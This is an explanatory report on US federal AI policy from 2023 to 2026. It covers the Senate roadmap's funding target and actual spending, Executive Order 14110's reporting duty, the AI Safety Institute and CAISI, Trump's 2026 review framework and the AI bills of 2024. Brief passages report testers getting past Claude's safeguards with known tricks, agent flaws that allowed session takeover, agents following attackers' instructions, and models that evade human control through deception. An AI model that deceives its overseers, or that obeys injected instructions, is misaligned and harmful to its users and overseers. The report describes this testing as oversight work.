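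The $32 billion target therefore came from a growth rate. The working group adopted it without estimating the cost of any of its listed priorities, which made the target easy to repeat but hard to defend item by item. Some items were also only loosely related to AI, such as repairs to NIST's buildings, which had a backlog of several years.

The last three years of the schedule, 2024 to 2026, add up to $56 billion (8 + 16 + 32). Some press accounts misreported the request. Jalonick (2024), in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, reported that the group wanted at least $32 billion over three years. The roadmap asks for at least $32 billion per year, as Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* (2024) reported. The mistake is understandable, since Schumer told the Senate about a "$32 billion surge in emergency funding" without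 saying what period it covered. It understates the request by almost half over the three years, and by much more after that.

The $32 billion target did not include defense spending. Schumer told reporters that the defense sum would probably be about as large, which implies a total of around $64 billion a year.

### What the government actually spent

Federal agencies pay for AI research out of their general research budgets, not from one dedicated appropriation from Congress, and report afterwards how much went to AI. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, adds up the amounts they report.

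| Fiscal year | Commission's target | Federal AI research | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $8 billion | $2.98 billion (enacted) | 37% |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.32 billion (requested) | 21% |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.8 billion (requested) | 9% |

Spending fell from $3.12 billion in 2023 to $2.98 billion in 2024. By the time the roadmap came out, Congress had already finished its spending bills for fiscal 2024, which had begun in October 2023, so the first year of the planned three-year increase had passed without a rise.

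CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts federal AI investment for 2025 at roughly $3.3 billion, but this matches the amount President Biden requested. The true figure was probably lower. Congress never passed regular spending bills for that year and largely kept research funding at the 2024 level, which would mean about $3 billion for AI.

The 2026 figure, from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), is also a request, in this case President Trump's. Congress did pass full-year bills for 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* found that only two of five major research funders, the Defense Department and the National Institutes of Health, received more through those bills than in 2025, so the NSF, the largest funder of core AI research, did not. Even if Congress had provided twice what Trump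 requested for AI, the total would have been less than a fifth of the target.

These totals are also generous. In 2024 only $1.79 billion went to projects whose main subject was AI, and the rest went to related work such as robotics and data analysis. NITRD calls its totals non-defense, yet they appear to include some military research. Federal Budget IQ, which analyzes federal spending, reports that the core AI request for 2025 included $314 million for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and $233 million for the rest of the Defense Department. A strictly civilian count would be further from the commission's target.

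Private investment in AI grew very quickly over the same period, and CSIS put it at more than $109 billion in 2024. CSIS argued that companies still tend to neglect research whose benefits they cannot keep for themselves, such as interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs. Schumer's hopes for explainability depended on this kind of research.

Congress allowed the AI Safety Institute only up to $10 million for fiscal 2024, about one three-thousandth of the roadmap's $32 billion target. The package for 2026 included up to the same amount for its successor, CAISI. The roadmap had put off rules for frontier models until better tests were available, but the government body best placed to develop those tests had less money than many start-ups.

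The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) was also smaller than planned. It is a shared pool of computing power, data and software for academics and others who cannot afford their own. A federal task force estimated in January 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. The NSF opened a pilot in January 2024, partly with computing time donated by companies including Microsoft and Nvidia. For the pilot's second year, the Biden administration requested $30 million, about 7 percent of the full version's estimated annual cost.

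The pilot's reliance on donations gives some support to AI Now's warning that public investment could strengthen the companies that already control AI infrastructure. A researcher who depends on a company's computers may hesitate to criticize it. But without the pilot, many academics, including those who study whether models are safe, would have had no access to such computers.

The CREATE AI Act would have given the NAIRR a permanent basis in law. Committees in both chambers approved it in 2024, but neither chamber passed it before the Congress ended in January 2025, and House members reintroduced it that March. The bill was an authorization, so even if it had passed, Congress would have had to appropriate the money separately.

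### Why the roadmap could not bind appropriators

The roadmap was a report by four senators and could not itself provide the money, which required an act of Congress. The senators addressed their request to the Senate Appropriations Committee, and all four told reporters that they would have to persuade colleagues to spend so much in an election year.

A 2023 law capped most annual spending for fiscal 2024 and 2025, which left no room in the ordinary budget for the $32 billion target. More money for AI would have meant less for something else, and the target was more than three times the NSF's entire budget. The agencies involved also depend on different spending bills. One funds the NSF, NASA and the Commerce Department, another the Energy Department, and a third the National Institutes of Health. The members who write each bill would have had to take a share of the money from programs that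 already had defenders.

The group therefore proposed emergency appropriations, which do not count against the caps if both Congress and the president designate the money as an emergency. Senators can challenge the designation, and keeping it can then take 60 votes. A slow increase in research spending also seems less like an emergency than hurricane relief does. Schumer argued that the United States would fall far behind without the money, and he had a precedent in the CHIPS and Science Act, which he had helped to design.

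The CHIPS and Science Act was a mixed precedent. The money it provided directly for chip manufacturing arrived, but it only authorized spending for much of the scientific research, and later Congresses did not provide the full sums. The roadmap asks Congress to fund the CHIPS and Science accounts that were "not yet fully funded". Appropriators had left part of a signed law unfunded for two years, so they could certainly ignore a report. Congress passed no emergency bill for AI research before Schumer lost control of the Senate's schedule in January 2025.

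## Executive action under existing law

The White House acted on AI while senators were still meeting with experts. A president cannot make law, but existing laws give federal agencies powers, staff and money, and a president can direct how agencies use them. Agencies can also sign agreements with willing companies. These actions don't need a vote in Congress, let alone 60 votes in the Senate, but the next president can usually undo them just as easily.

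### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

President Biden first sought voluntary promises from AI companies, which required no legal authority. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies said they would test new models before release, partly with outside experts, and share information about risks with each other and governments. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, from theft. They would invite outsiders to report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, research harms such as bias, and use AI on problems such as cancer. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in 2024.

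The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then available. The companies did not agree on what would count as failing a test, or on who would check that they had run one. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, so a clearly false promise carried some legal risk, but most of these promises were too vague for a violation to be clear.

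In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded the 16 signatories on their public disclosures. The average score was 53 percent overall and 17 percent for protecting model weights. The second figure probably understates what the companies did, since some may have kept good security private, but outsiders had little public information with which to verify it.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such regulation, so the 2023 commitments still have no end date.

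### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). It consists mostly of instructions to agencies, on subjects ranging from hospitals to hiring AI specialists, but in section 4.2 Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from private companies within 90 days.

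An executive order cannot create such a duty by itself. Biden needed an existing law that let the government demand information, and he chose the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The act is best known for letting a president put the government's orders ahead of a company's other orders. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Biden used a much milder power, found in Title VII of the act, that only covers gathering information. That power includes collecting reports for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Earlier presidential and departmental orders had delegated it to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that also handles export controls.

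Because the act concerns defense, the bureau had to justify safety reports on defense grounds. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), it argued that makers of military equipment were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know whether the underlying models were reliable and secure. The bureau also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities that an adversary or terrorist group could use. This second reason was much closer to the warnings Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio had given senators.

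The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that made it much easier for non-experts to build biological or nuclear weapons, models that enabled powerful cyberattacks, and models that evaded human control through deception. As a temporary test, Biden used computing power, with limits that the Commerce Department could revise:

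- more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train a model
- more than 10^23 operations if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences, such as DNA
- for a computing cluster, a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second

A cluster at the limit, running at full theoretical speed, would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, the figure for general models. Real training runs fall well short of that speed, so a run of that size would take closer to a month.

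A developer had to report its current and planned training runs, who owned and possessed the model weights, and how it protected both the runs and the weights. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what it had done about any problems. Until the government published guidance on such tests, this requirement covered any tests the company had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing people or events, and self-replication. A company that had run no tests therefore had no test results to report, as Malo Bourgon had warned. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

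The reports went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which sent a mandatory survey to companies on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. The act bars the government from publishing such information unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. The government could therefore learn much more than before, but neither the public nor most researchers could check what companies told officials.

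The proposed rule, published that September, would have made the reports quarterly. Companies would have told the bureau about any covered training run or cluster they planned in the next six months, then answered detailed questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year across all the companies, equal to two or three full-time employees, which was very little for an industry spending billions of dollars on computers. The bureau had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

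### How large is 10^26?

Engineers often estimate the computing needed to train a language model with a simple approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. For each token, the model uses each of its parameters in one multiplication and one addition, two operations in total. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

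Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is 38 percent of the threshold, so one of the largest open models of its time was not covered. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with a model of the same size. The company might still have had to report its computing clusters or its plans for a larger model.

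The bureau acknowledged that the threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the limits for models or clusters. The threshold therefore exempted small companies, as Sam Altman had wanted a licensing system to do. It was designed for the next generation of models but was not in force long enough to cover many of them. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Elon Musk's company xAI used several times 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, which it released in February 2025, when Biden's order was no longer in force.

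### What the order could not do

Section 4.2 did not give anyone the power to stop a release. A company could tell the bureau that its model had done alarmingly well in tests on biological weapons and still release it the next day. Licensing of the kind Blumenthal and Hawley proposed would have needed a new law.

Biden also could not create new penalties. Under the Defense Production Act, someone who willfully refuses to provide required information faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, though executives would presumably take prison more seriously. Only Congress could have set a fine large enough to matter, let injured people sue under a new law, or funded a permanent regulator.

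Critics thought Biden had already gone too far. The Mercatus Center contrasted the order's broad concerns, including discrimination and job losses, with its reliance on a Cold War defense law for testing and reporting. That criticism is fair for the order as a whole, but less so for section 4.2, which covered only models that posed serious risks. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* argued more broadly that presidents were gradually stretching the act and that Congress should restrict it.

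Congress could have settled the matter either way. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* notes that lawmakers can expand or narrow the act's definitions and override a president's delegation of its powers. Congress must also keep renewing the act, and the extension in force in early 2026 ran only through September of that year. A House bill to overhaul the act, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, would give agency officials some decisions that now belong to the president. A reporting duty in its own statute would not have depended on the act's definitions, delegations or renewal.

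### The AI Safety Institute and its new name

On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST, the standards agency, which the order already required to write guidance on testing. The institute had no power to inspect companies or demand access to their models, so it relied on cooperation. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

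That autumn, the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers tried publicly known tricks for getting around the model's safeguards, and most of them worked. The results were useful to Anthropic, but the testers had no authority to make it fix anything.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. But he kept the institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation. The center was to be the industry's main contact in the government and to focus on foreign AI systems and national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological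 weapons.

The testing work largely continued under the new name. OpenAI said that in July 2025 CAISI's testers found two new vulnerabilities in its ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user. Combined with a known weakness, they could let an attacker take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In September CAISI reported that agents based on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models were about 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow an attacker's malicious instructions.

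The ChatGPT case is good evidence that voluntary testing can work when the company also wants the flaw fixed, but it provides little evidence of what would happen if the fix delayed a profitable product by six months.

### Trump's turn to testing in 2026

In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI that month, but postponed the ceremony hours beforehand. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he quietly signed a revised version less than two weeks later.

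The new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities. The review would work as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities.
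2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

Under this plan, the government judges a model by what it can do, as the Senate working group's roadmap had recommended, and not by how much computing power its developer used. This improves on Biden's threshold, but Trump's framework is much narrower, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that deceived its operators, would qualify only if it was also good at hacking. Trump also added a clause that bars reading the section as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

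Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that it was still unpublished.

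There is good reason to keep the tests secret, since a detailed test of hacking ability could help hackers or let developers train a model to pass it. This reason doesn't apply to basic information such as which companies take part, what they have agreed to and what happens after a bad result. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that people should not have to take AI safety on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

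According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the framework excludes open models. This exclusion is particularly hard to defend. A capable open model needs a review before release even more than a closed one does, because nobody can recall a model once it is published.

CAISI's position also weakened. Under the order, the NSA decides which models are covered, and the Commerce Department is only one of several bodies it works with. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader, that it had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House. Outside experts were able to examine the center's methods in its evaluation of DeepSeek, but they cannot do so for its newer work.

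### What is required and what is voluntary

| Measure | Began | Required by law? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments to the White House | July 2023 | No | Never replaced by regulation |
| Reports to the Commerce Department | January 2024 | Yes | Ended in January 2025 |
| Testing agreements with the institute, later CAISI | August 2024 | No | Extended to three more developers in May 2026 |
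| Review before release under Trump's order | August 2026 | No | Framework finished but not public |

No federal law or rule now requires a frontier developer to tell the government about a training run, test a model for dangerous capabilities, share the results or delay a release. Developers must still obey general laws, such as those on fraud, discrimination and export controls, and the terms of any government contracts. Some states require more, as California does under SB 53. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws.

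A company may still find it hard to refuse a voluntary request. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House publicly urged Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others were already doing. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the review was truly voluntary among the open questions.

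The government is a major customer of these companies and has used its legal powers as a threat. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that he might invoke the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic dropped its limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic did not want Claude used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein pointed out that Hegseth was probably threatening to use the act's power to compel production, which is far more coercive than the reporting duty that Republicans had called overreach. He thought the threat could work even if the government would lose in court.

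This kind of pressure is a poor substitute for a safety law. A company that gives in cannot be sure what the government will demand next, and in Anthropic's case it demanded fewer restrictions.

### Did executive action take the pressure off Congress?

If the president is already dealing with a problem, members of Congress have less reason to take a difficult vote on it. There is some evidence that this happened with AI. When the working group wrote its roadmap, companies already had to report to the Commerce Department, and the group did not ask committees to put that requirement into law. In September 2026 Trump said the government already had tremendous power over AI companies. Even Hawley, who wants mandatory testing, told Roll Call (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026) that he was glad the administration was doing some of it informally. But he still wanted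 a law to make sure the testing continued.

Most of the evidence suggests the opposite. Blumenthal and Schumer both dismissed voluntary promises in 2023, and Blumenthal and Hawley published their licensing plan less than two months after the companies made those promises. Trump's review in 2026 also seems to have increased the demand for action. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that members of Congress criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) reported that in September Schumer asked for a classified briefing on the framework and suggested that Congress might have to act if the administration did not.

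Between the two orders, from January 2025 to June 2026, neither Biden's reporting duty nor Trump's framework was in effect. If executive action had been the main reason Congress didn't legislate, a frontier-AI statute should have become more likely in those 17 months, but Congress didn't pass one. This is only a rough test, because Republicans, who were generally more skeptical of AI regulation, had just taken control of both the Senate and the White House. Still, it suggests that executive action was at most a minor reason for the lack of a law.

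### Did Biden's order make AI safety partisan?

This claim is better supported, at least for 2024 and 2025. In 2023 Hawley supported licensing and Lindsey Graham supported a new agency. By January 2024, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024), Republican lawmakers, conservative activists and technology lobbyists were trying to weaken Biden's order days before its first major deadlines. That July the Republican platform promised to repeal the order, calling it dangerous and a vehicle for left-wing ideas. Ted Cruz also objected to a bill to establish the AI Safety Institute in law. A Republican who supported mandatory reporting in 2024 would have been defending a Biden policy that the party's presidential candidate had promised to cancel.

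Biden probably made this worse by combining the reporting requirement with policies on racial equity, labor unions and immigration. Republicans had reasons to oppose those sections even if they had no objection to testing AI models for biological weapons risks. A separate order on frontier models would have given them less to oppose.

However, some of the opposition was to Biden's use of emergency powers, which a statute would have made unnecessary. Someone who sincerely objected to his use of the Defense Production Act could have supported a law with the same reporting duty. The technology lobbyists objected to the duty itself and would probably have fought a bill too. Two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, put their names to the roadmap more than six months after the order, so at least some in the party were still willing to work on the subject.

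The partisan division had also weakened by 2026. Trump's administration was testing frontier models, and Hawley and Blumenthal were still working together. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would let the government stop the release of an unsafe model, a power Biden's order did not give officials.

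## How the narrower AI bills moved and where they stopped

The AI bills that went furthest in the Senate in 2024 were much more modest than proposals to license AI. Most would have supported research or the development of voluntary standards, or protected people from fake images. Nearly all had sponsors from both parties. None of the bills in this section became law before the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, but the next Congress enacted one of them, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, that spring.

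### What the bills would have done

The Future of AI Innovation Act was the bill most relevant to frontier AI. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, sponsored it with Todd Young. It would have authorized the AI Safety Institute in law. The Biden administration had created the institute without a statute, so a later president could abolish it. MeriTalk reported that the institute would develop voluntary standards and tests, and that national laboratories would help assess the most complex models. The bill would not have required developers to submit a model or follow the standards.

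The House version, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, called the new body a center and left "safety" out of its name. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) pointed out a drafting problem in the Senate bill, which told "the Director" to establish the institute. This presumably meant the head of NIST, but another part of the bill used the same title for the head of the National Science Foundation. The House bill clearly gave the job to the Commerce Department official who runs NIST. Negotiators could easily have settled these differences.

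John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, sponsored the *Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) Artificial Intelligence Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024). Under the bill, NIST would have written voluntary guidelines for companies' internal evaluations of AI systems and for outside auditors with no financial ties to the company. The Commerce Department would also have studied whether the country had enough capable auditors, which Congress would need to know before making audits mandatory. The TEST AI Act, from Ben Ray Luján, John Thune and three colleagues, would have encouraged NIST and the Energy Department to build facilities for testing AI, according to Akin's *Senators Introduce Bipartisan TEST AI Act* (2023).

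Thune, then the second-ranking Senate Republican, and Amy Klobuchar proposed stricter rules in the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. The committee's version, printed in *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2024), would have applied to companies that used AI to decide who got housing, a job, credit, health care or insurance. A company would have had to report to the Commerce Department on how it managed the risks before using such a system and every year afterwards. The bill would have required the system's developer to give that company information about the training data and known risks. Companies that used AI for the most sensitive purposes, such as running critical infrastructure, would also have had to assess the risks at least 30 days before deployment.

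These duties were binding, and the Commerce Department could have taken enforcement action against companies that ignored them. But they depended on how a company used AI, much as IBM had recommended in 2023, so the bill was not a frontier-AI statute. A frontier developer would have had to provide information when it supplied a model for one of these decisions, but it would not have had to test a new model for dangerous capabilities.

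Other committees handled bills on elections, sexual images and government purchases. The table shows how far each of the main bills went in the 118th Congress.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Purpose | Last stage reached | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Cantwell (D), Young (R) | Authorize the AI Safety Institute | Senate calendar, December 2024 | Opposition from Ted Cruz and a few other Republicans |
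| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Require reports and risk assessments for important uses | Senate calendar, December 2024 | No floor vote before the Congress ended |
| VET AI Act | Hickenlooper (D), Capito (R) | Write voluntary guidelines for audits | Senate calendar, December 2024 | No floor vote before the Congress ended |
| TEST AI Act | Luján (D), Thune (R) | Build facilities for testing AI | Senate calendar, December 2024 | No floor vote before the Congress ended |
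| PREPARED for AI Act | Gary Peters (D), Thom Tillis (R) | Set rules for AI the government buys | Senate calendar, December 2024 | No floor vote before the Congress ended |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Klobuchar (D), Josh Hawley (R) | Ban deceptive AI content about federal candidates | Request for unanimous consent, July 2024 | Objection by Deb Fischer |
| AI Transparency in Elections Act | Klobuchar (D), Lisa Murkowski (R) | Require labels on political ads made with AI | Request for unanimous consent, July 2024 | Objection by Fischer |
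| DEFIANCE Act | Dick Durbin (D), Lindsey Graham (R) | Let victims of sexual deepfakes sue | Passed the Senate, July 2024 | No House vote |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Criminalize publishing intimate images without consent and require platforms to remove them | Passed the Senate, December 2024 | No House vote; enacted in the next Congress |

### The Commerce Committee markup of 31 July 2024

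The Commerce Committee had planned to vote on some of its AI bills in May, but DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) noted that the committee pulled several, including the Future of AI Innovation Act, from the agenda. Disputes over policy and scheduling delayed the markup more than once. By the time the committee met on 31 July, the Senate was about to leave for its August recess, and the election was three months away.

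Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments. One would have replaced the entire Future of AI Innovation Act with a ten-year moratorium on AI regulations found in Biden's executive order, or in a set of principles the White House had published as an AI Bill of Rights. Congress would also have had to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department. The amendment had no co-sponsors, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024), and Cruz did not call it up when the committee debated the bill. A transcript from Forbes shows that he asked for votes on three others:

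- A ban on requiring environmental or climate assessments of AI lost by 14 votes to 12.
- A repeal of Biden's executive order also lost by 14 to 12, with every Republican who voted supporting it. Cruz predicted that Trump would rescind the order on his first day in office, and he was right.
- A limit on agencies' agreements with foreign governments about AI regulation lost by 15 to 11, with Young joining the Democrats. While arguing for it, Cruz said it would stop agencies from making such agreements without notifying Congress, but the text he read out went further and required both chambers to approve each one.

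Cantwell replied that none of the bills before the committee included the executive order. The votes support her distinction. Three Republicans, Young, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, voted to repeal the order but also sponsored the bill to authorize the institute. They evidently saw no conflict between wanting government testing of AI and opposing Biden's policies.

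Cruz disagreed in his opening statement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He accused wealthy AI companies of exaggerating the danger of their own products and placing former employees in government to write the rules. He said the companies then applauded the new bureaucracy because it would protect them from competitors. He wanted AI laws to be "incremental and targeted", warning that heavy regulation would help China and crediting light regulation of the internet for the US economy outgrowing Europe's.

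Part of the accusation was plausible. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the bill that week, Transformer reported, and Sam Altman had asked for a licensing agency a year earlier. But a company needs binding rules to keep competitors out, and the institute's guidelines would have been voluntary. The bill's supporters also included groups that rarely agree. Cantwell pointed to a letter signed by both Palantir, the defense contractor, and Public Knowledge, the consumer group that had called for a digital regulator at the sixth forum.

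Cruz had a better argument about voluntary standards, which can become mandatory if regulators later adopt them. The Thune-Klobuchar bill would have made this easier by requiring NIST to use its voluntary risk framework when it advised agencies on regulating important uses of AI. This is a stronger reason to watch what agencies do with the standards than to oppose the institute. Regulators can write AI rules without the institute, and their rules would probably be worse if nobody in government had tested the technology.

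Democrats accepted two of Cruz's amendments to the Future of AI Innovation Act before the committee approved it by voice vote, which does not record how each member voted. One amendment directed the White House to prevent agencies from advising that AI should be designed "in an equitable way" or that developers should assess its unequal effects on different groups. Democrats' allies had criticized the Senate working group's roadmap for neglecting bias, so this was a considerable concession, but it did not win Cruz's support.

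The Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Executive Session* (2024), shows that the committee also approved the Thune-Klobuchar, VET AI and TEST AI bills by voice vote. The committee amended the VET AI Act, removing "negative societal impact" from the list of things a company's internal evaluation should look for and dropping an option to publish the guidelines through the AI Safety Institute. The CREATE AI Act, on research computing, passed 19 to 7.

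To keep Republican support, Democrats also gave up one of their own proposals. Ed Markey of Massachusetts offered an amendment directing NIST to develop ways to measure AI's energy and water use, with voluntary reporting by companies. Hickenlooper sympathized but said they needed more agreement between the parties first, and Markey withdrew the amendment because he lacked the votes.

The markup was a success for Cantwell, but she did not formally report the bills to the Senate until mid-December, more than four months later. A bill cannot join the Senate's calendar until its committee has reported it. According to its official record, U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) was reported on 18 December, about two weeks before the Congress ended. The delay probably mattered less than it seems, because senators can agree to take up a bill that is still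 in committee. But that requires unanimous consent, and Cruz was opposed.

### Klobuchar's election bills on the floor

On the afternoon of the Commerce markup, Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass two election bills by unanimous consent. Her Rules Committee had approved both in May. It had also approved a third bill, for voluntary guidelines to help election officials deal with AI, according to Mintz's *Senators Advance Three Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024).

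The first, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, would have banned distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or images of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. It would have let candidates sue over violations and exempted parody, satire and news reporting. In the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 2770* (2024), Klobuchar recalled a New Hampshire robocall that imitated Biden's voice to discourage people from voting. She said 18 states, some led by each party, already had laws on AI in elections. Companies including OpenAI and Microsoft supported her bill, partly because it would give them a clear legal reason to remove fakes.

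Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the senior Republican on the Rules Committee, objected. She shared the concern about deepfakes but said the bill was too broad and would prohibit political ads made with ordinary image and video editing programs. In her view, its vague terms would discourage speech that the First Amendment protects. She also said it reused parts of the For the People Act, a large Democratic elections bill that Republicans had blocked in 2021.

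Klobuchar then asked for the AI Transparency in Elections Act, which required a disclaimer on political ads that were substantially generated by AI. Minor changes such as cropping or color editing did not count. She mentioned a video that Elon Musk had shared days earlier, in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice said things she had never said. It was a parody, so the first bill would not have banned it, but Klobuchar thought viewers should know it was fake. Fischer objected again, arguing that the bill echoed earlier Democratic proposals on political advertising that had failed because they burdened free speech (Congressional Record, *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3875*, 2024).

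Fischer overstated what the first bill would have prohibited, because it applied only to deceptive content, not every edited image. Her constitutional concern was more serious. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a similar California law after the man who made the Harris parody sued. The judge found that the law restricted too much protected speech, including humor. Klobuchar's exception for parody might have helped her bill survive a similar challenge, but courts are especially suspicious of laws that ban political speech.

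The objection to disclaimers was weaker because, as Klobuchar said, the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld laws requiring political advertisers to disclose information. She hoped to reach an agreement with Fischer on the disclaimer bill in the fall, but they did not reach one before the election.

Schumer, who supported both bills, could have tried to overcome Fischer's objections by filing for cloture, but he would have needed at least nine Republican votes, and the Senate was about to leave for August. Klobuchar had named three Republicans who supported one bill or the other: Hawley, Susan Collins of Maine and Murkowski. That was good evidence of bipartisan support, but well short of the votes needed.

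### The year-end package

The sponsors' best remaining chance was to attach their bills to a must-pass year-end bill. Observers had expected this since the summer. Mintz, in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), thought this was probably Schumer's plan because so little time remained for separate votes. Tony Samp, who headed AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, told Axios in *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills* (2024) that November and December had always been the most likely time for a compromise.

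According to Dowdall's *Congress makes incremental progress on AI policy*, Schumer and the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, both planned to add bills on research and other priorities to the annual defense act or a government funding bill. The talks collapsed by the first week of December. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the package would have included safety duties for frontier developers, so its failure mainly left the government's research and testing programs without a basis in law.

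Schumer said on the Senate floor on 10 December that both parties had made significant compromises and that he and Johnson had agreed to keep the committees working toward a deal that year (Congressional Record, 2024). After the election, he said, "Senate Republicans chose to walk away", though later in the speech he blamed only a handful of Republicans. He thanked Young and Mike Rounds for their work and said that his talks with Johnson were continuing.

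The Republican account focused more on policy than on the election. Axios reported that Cruz and a few other Senate Republicans had objected to several AI measures that lawmakers wanted to put in a must-pass bill. Cruz regarded the bills, even those with Republican sponsors and industry support, as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. Young defended the Future of AI Innovation Act, saying nobody had ever offered "a substantive objection to it". He planned to reintroduce it and was happy to rename it.

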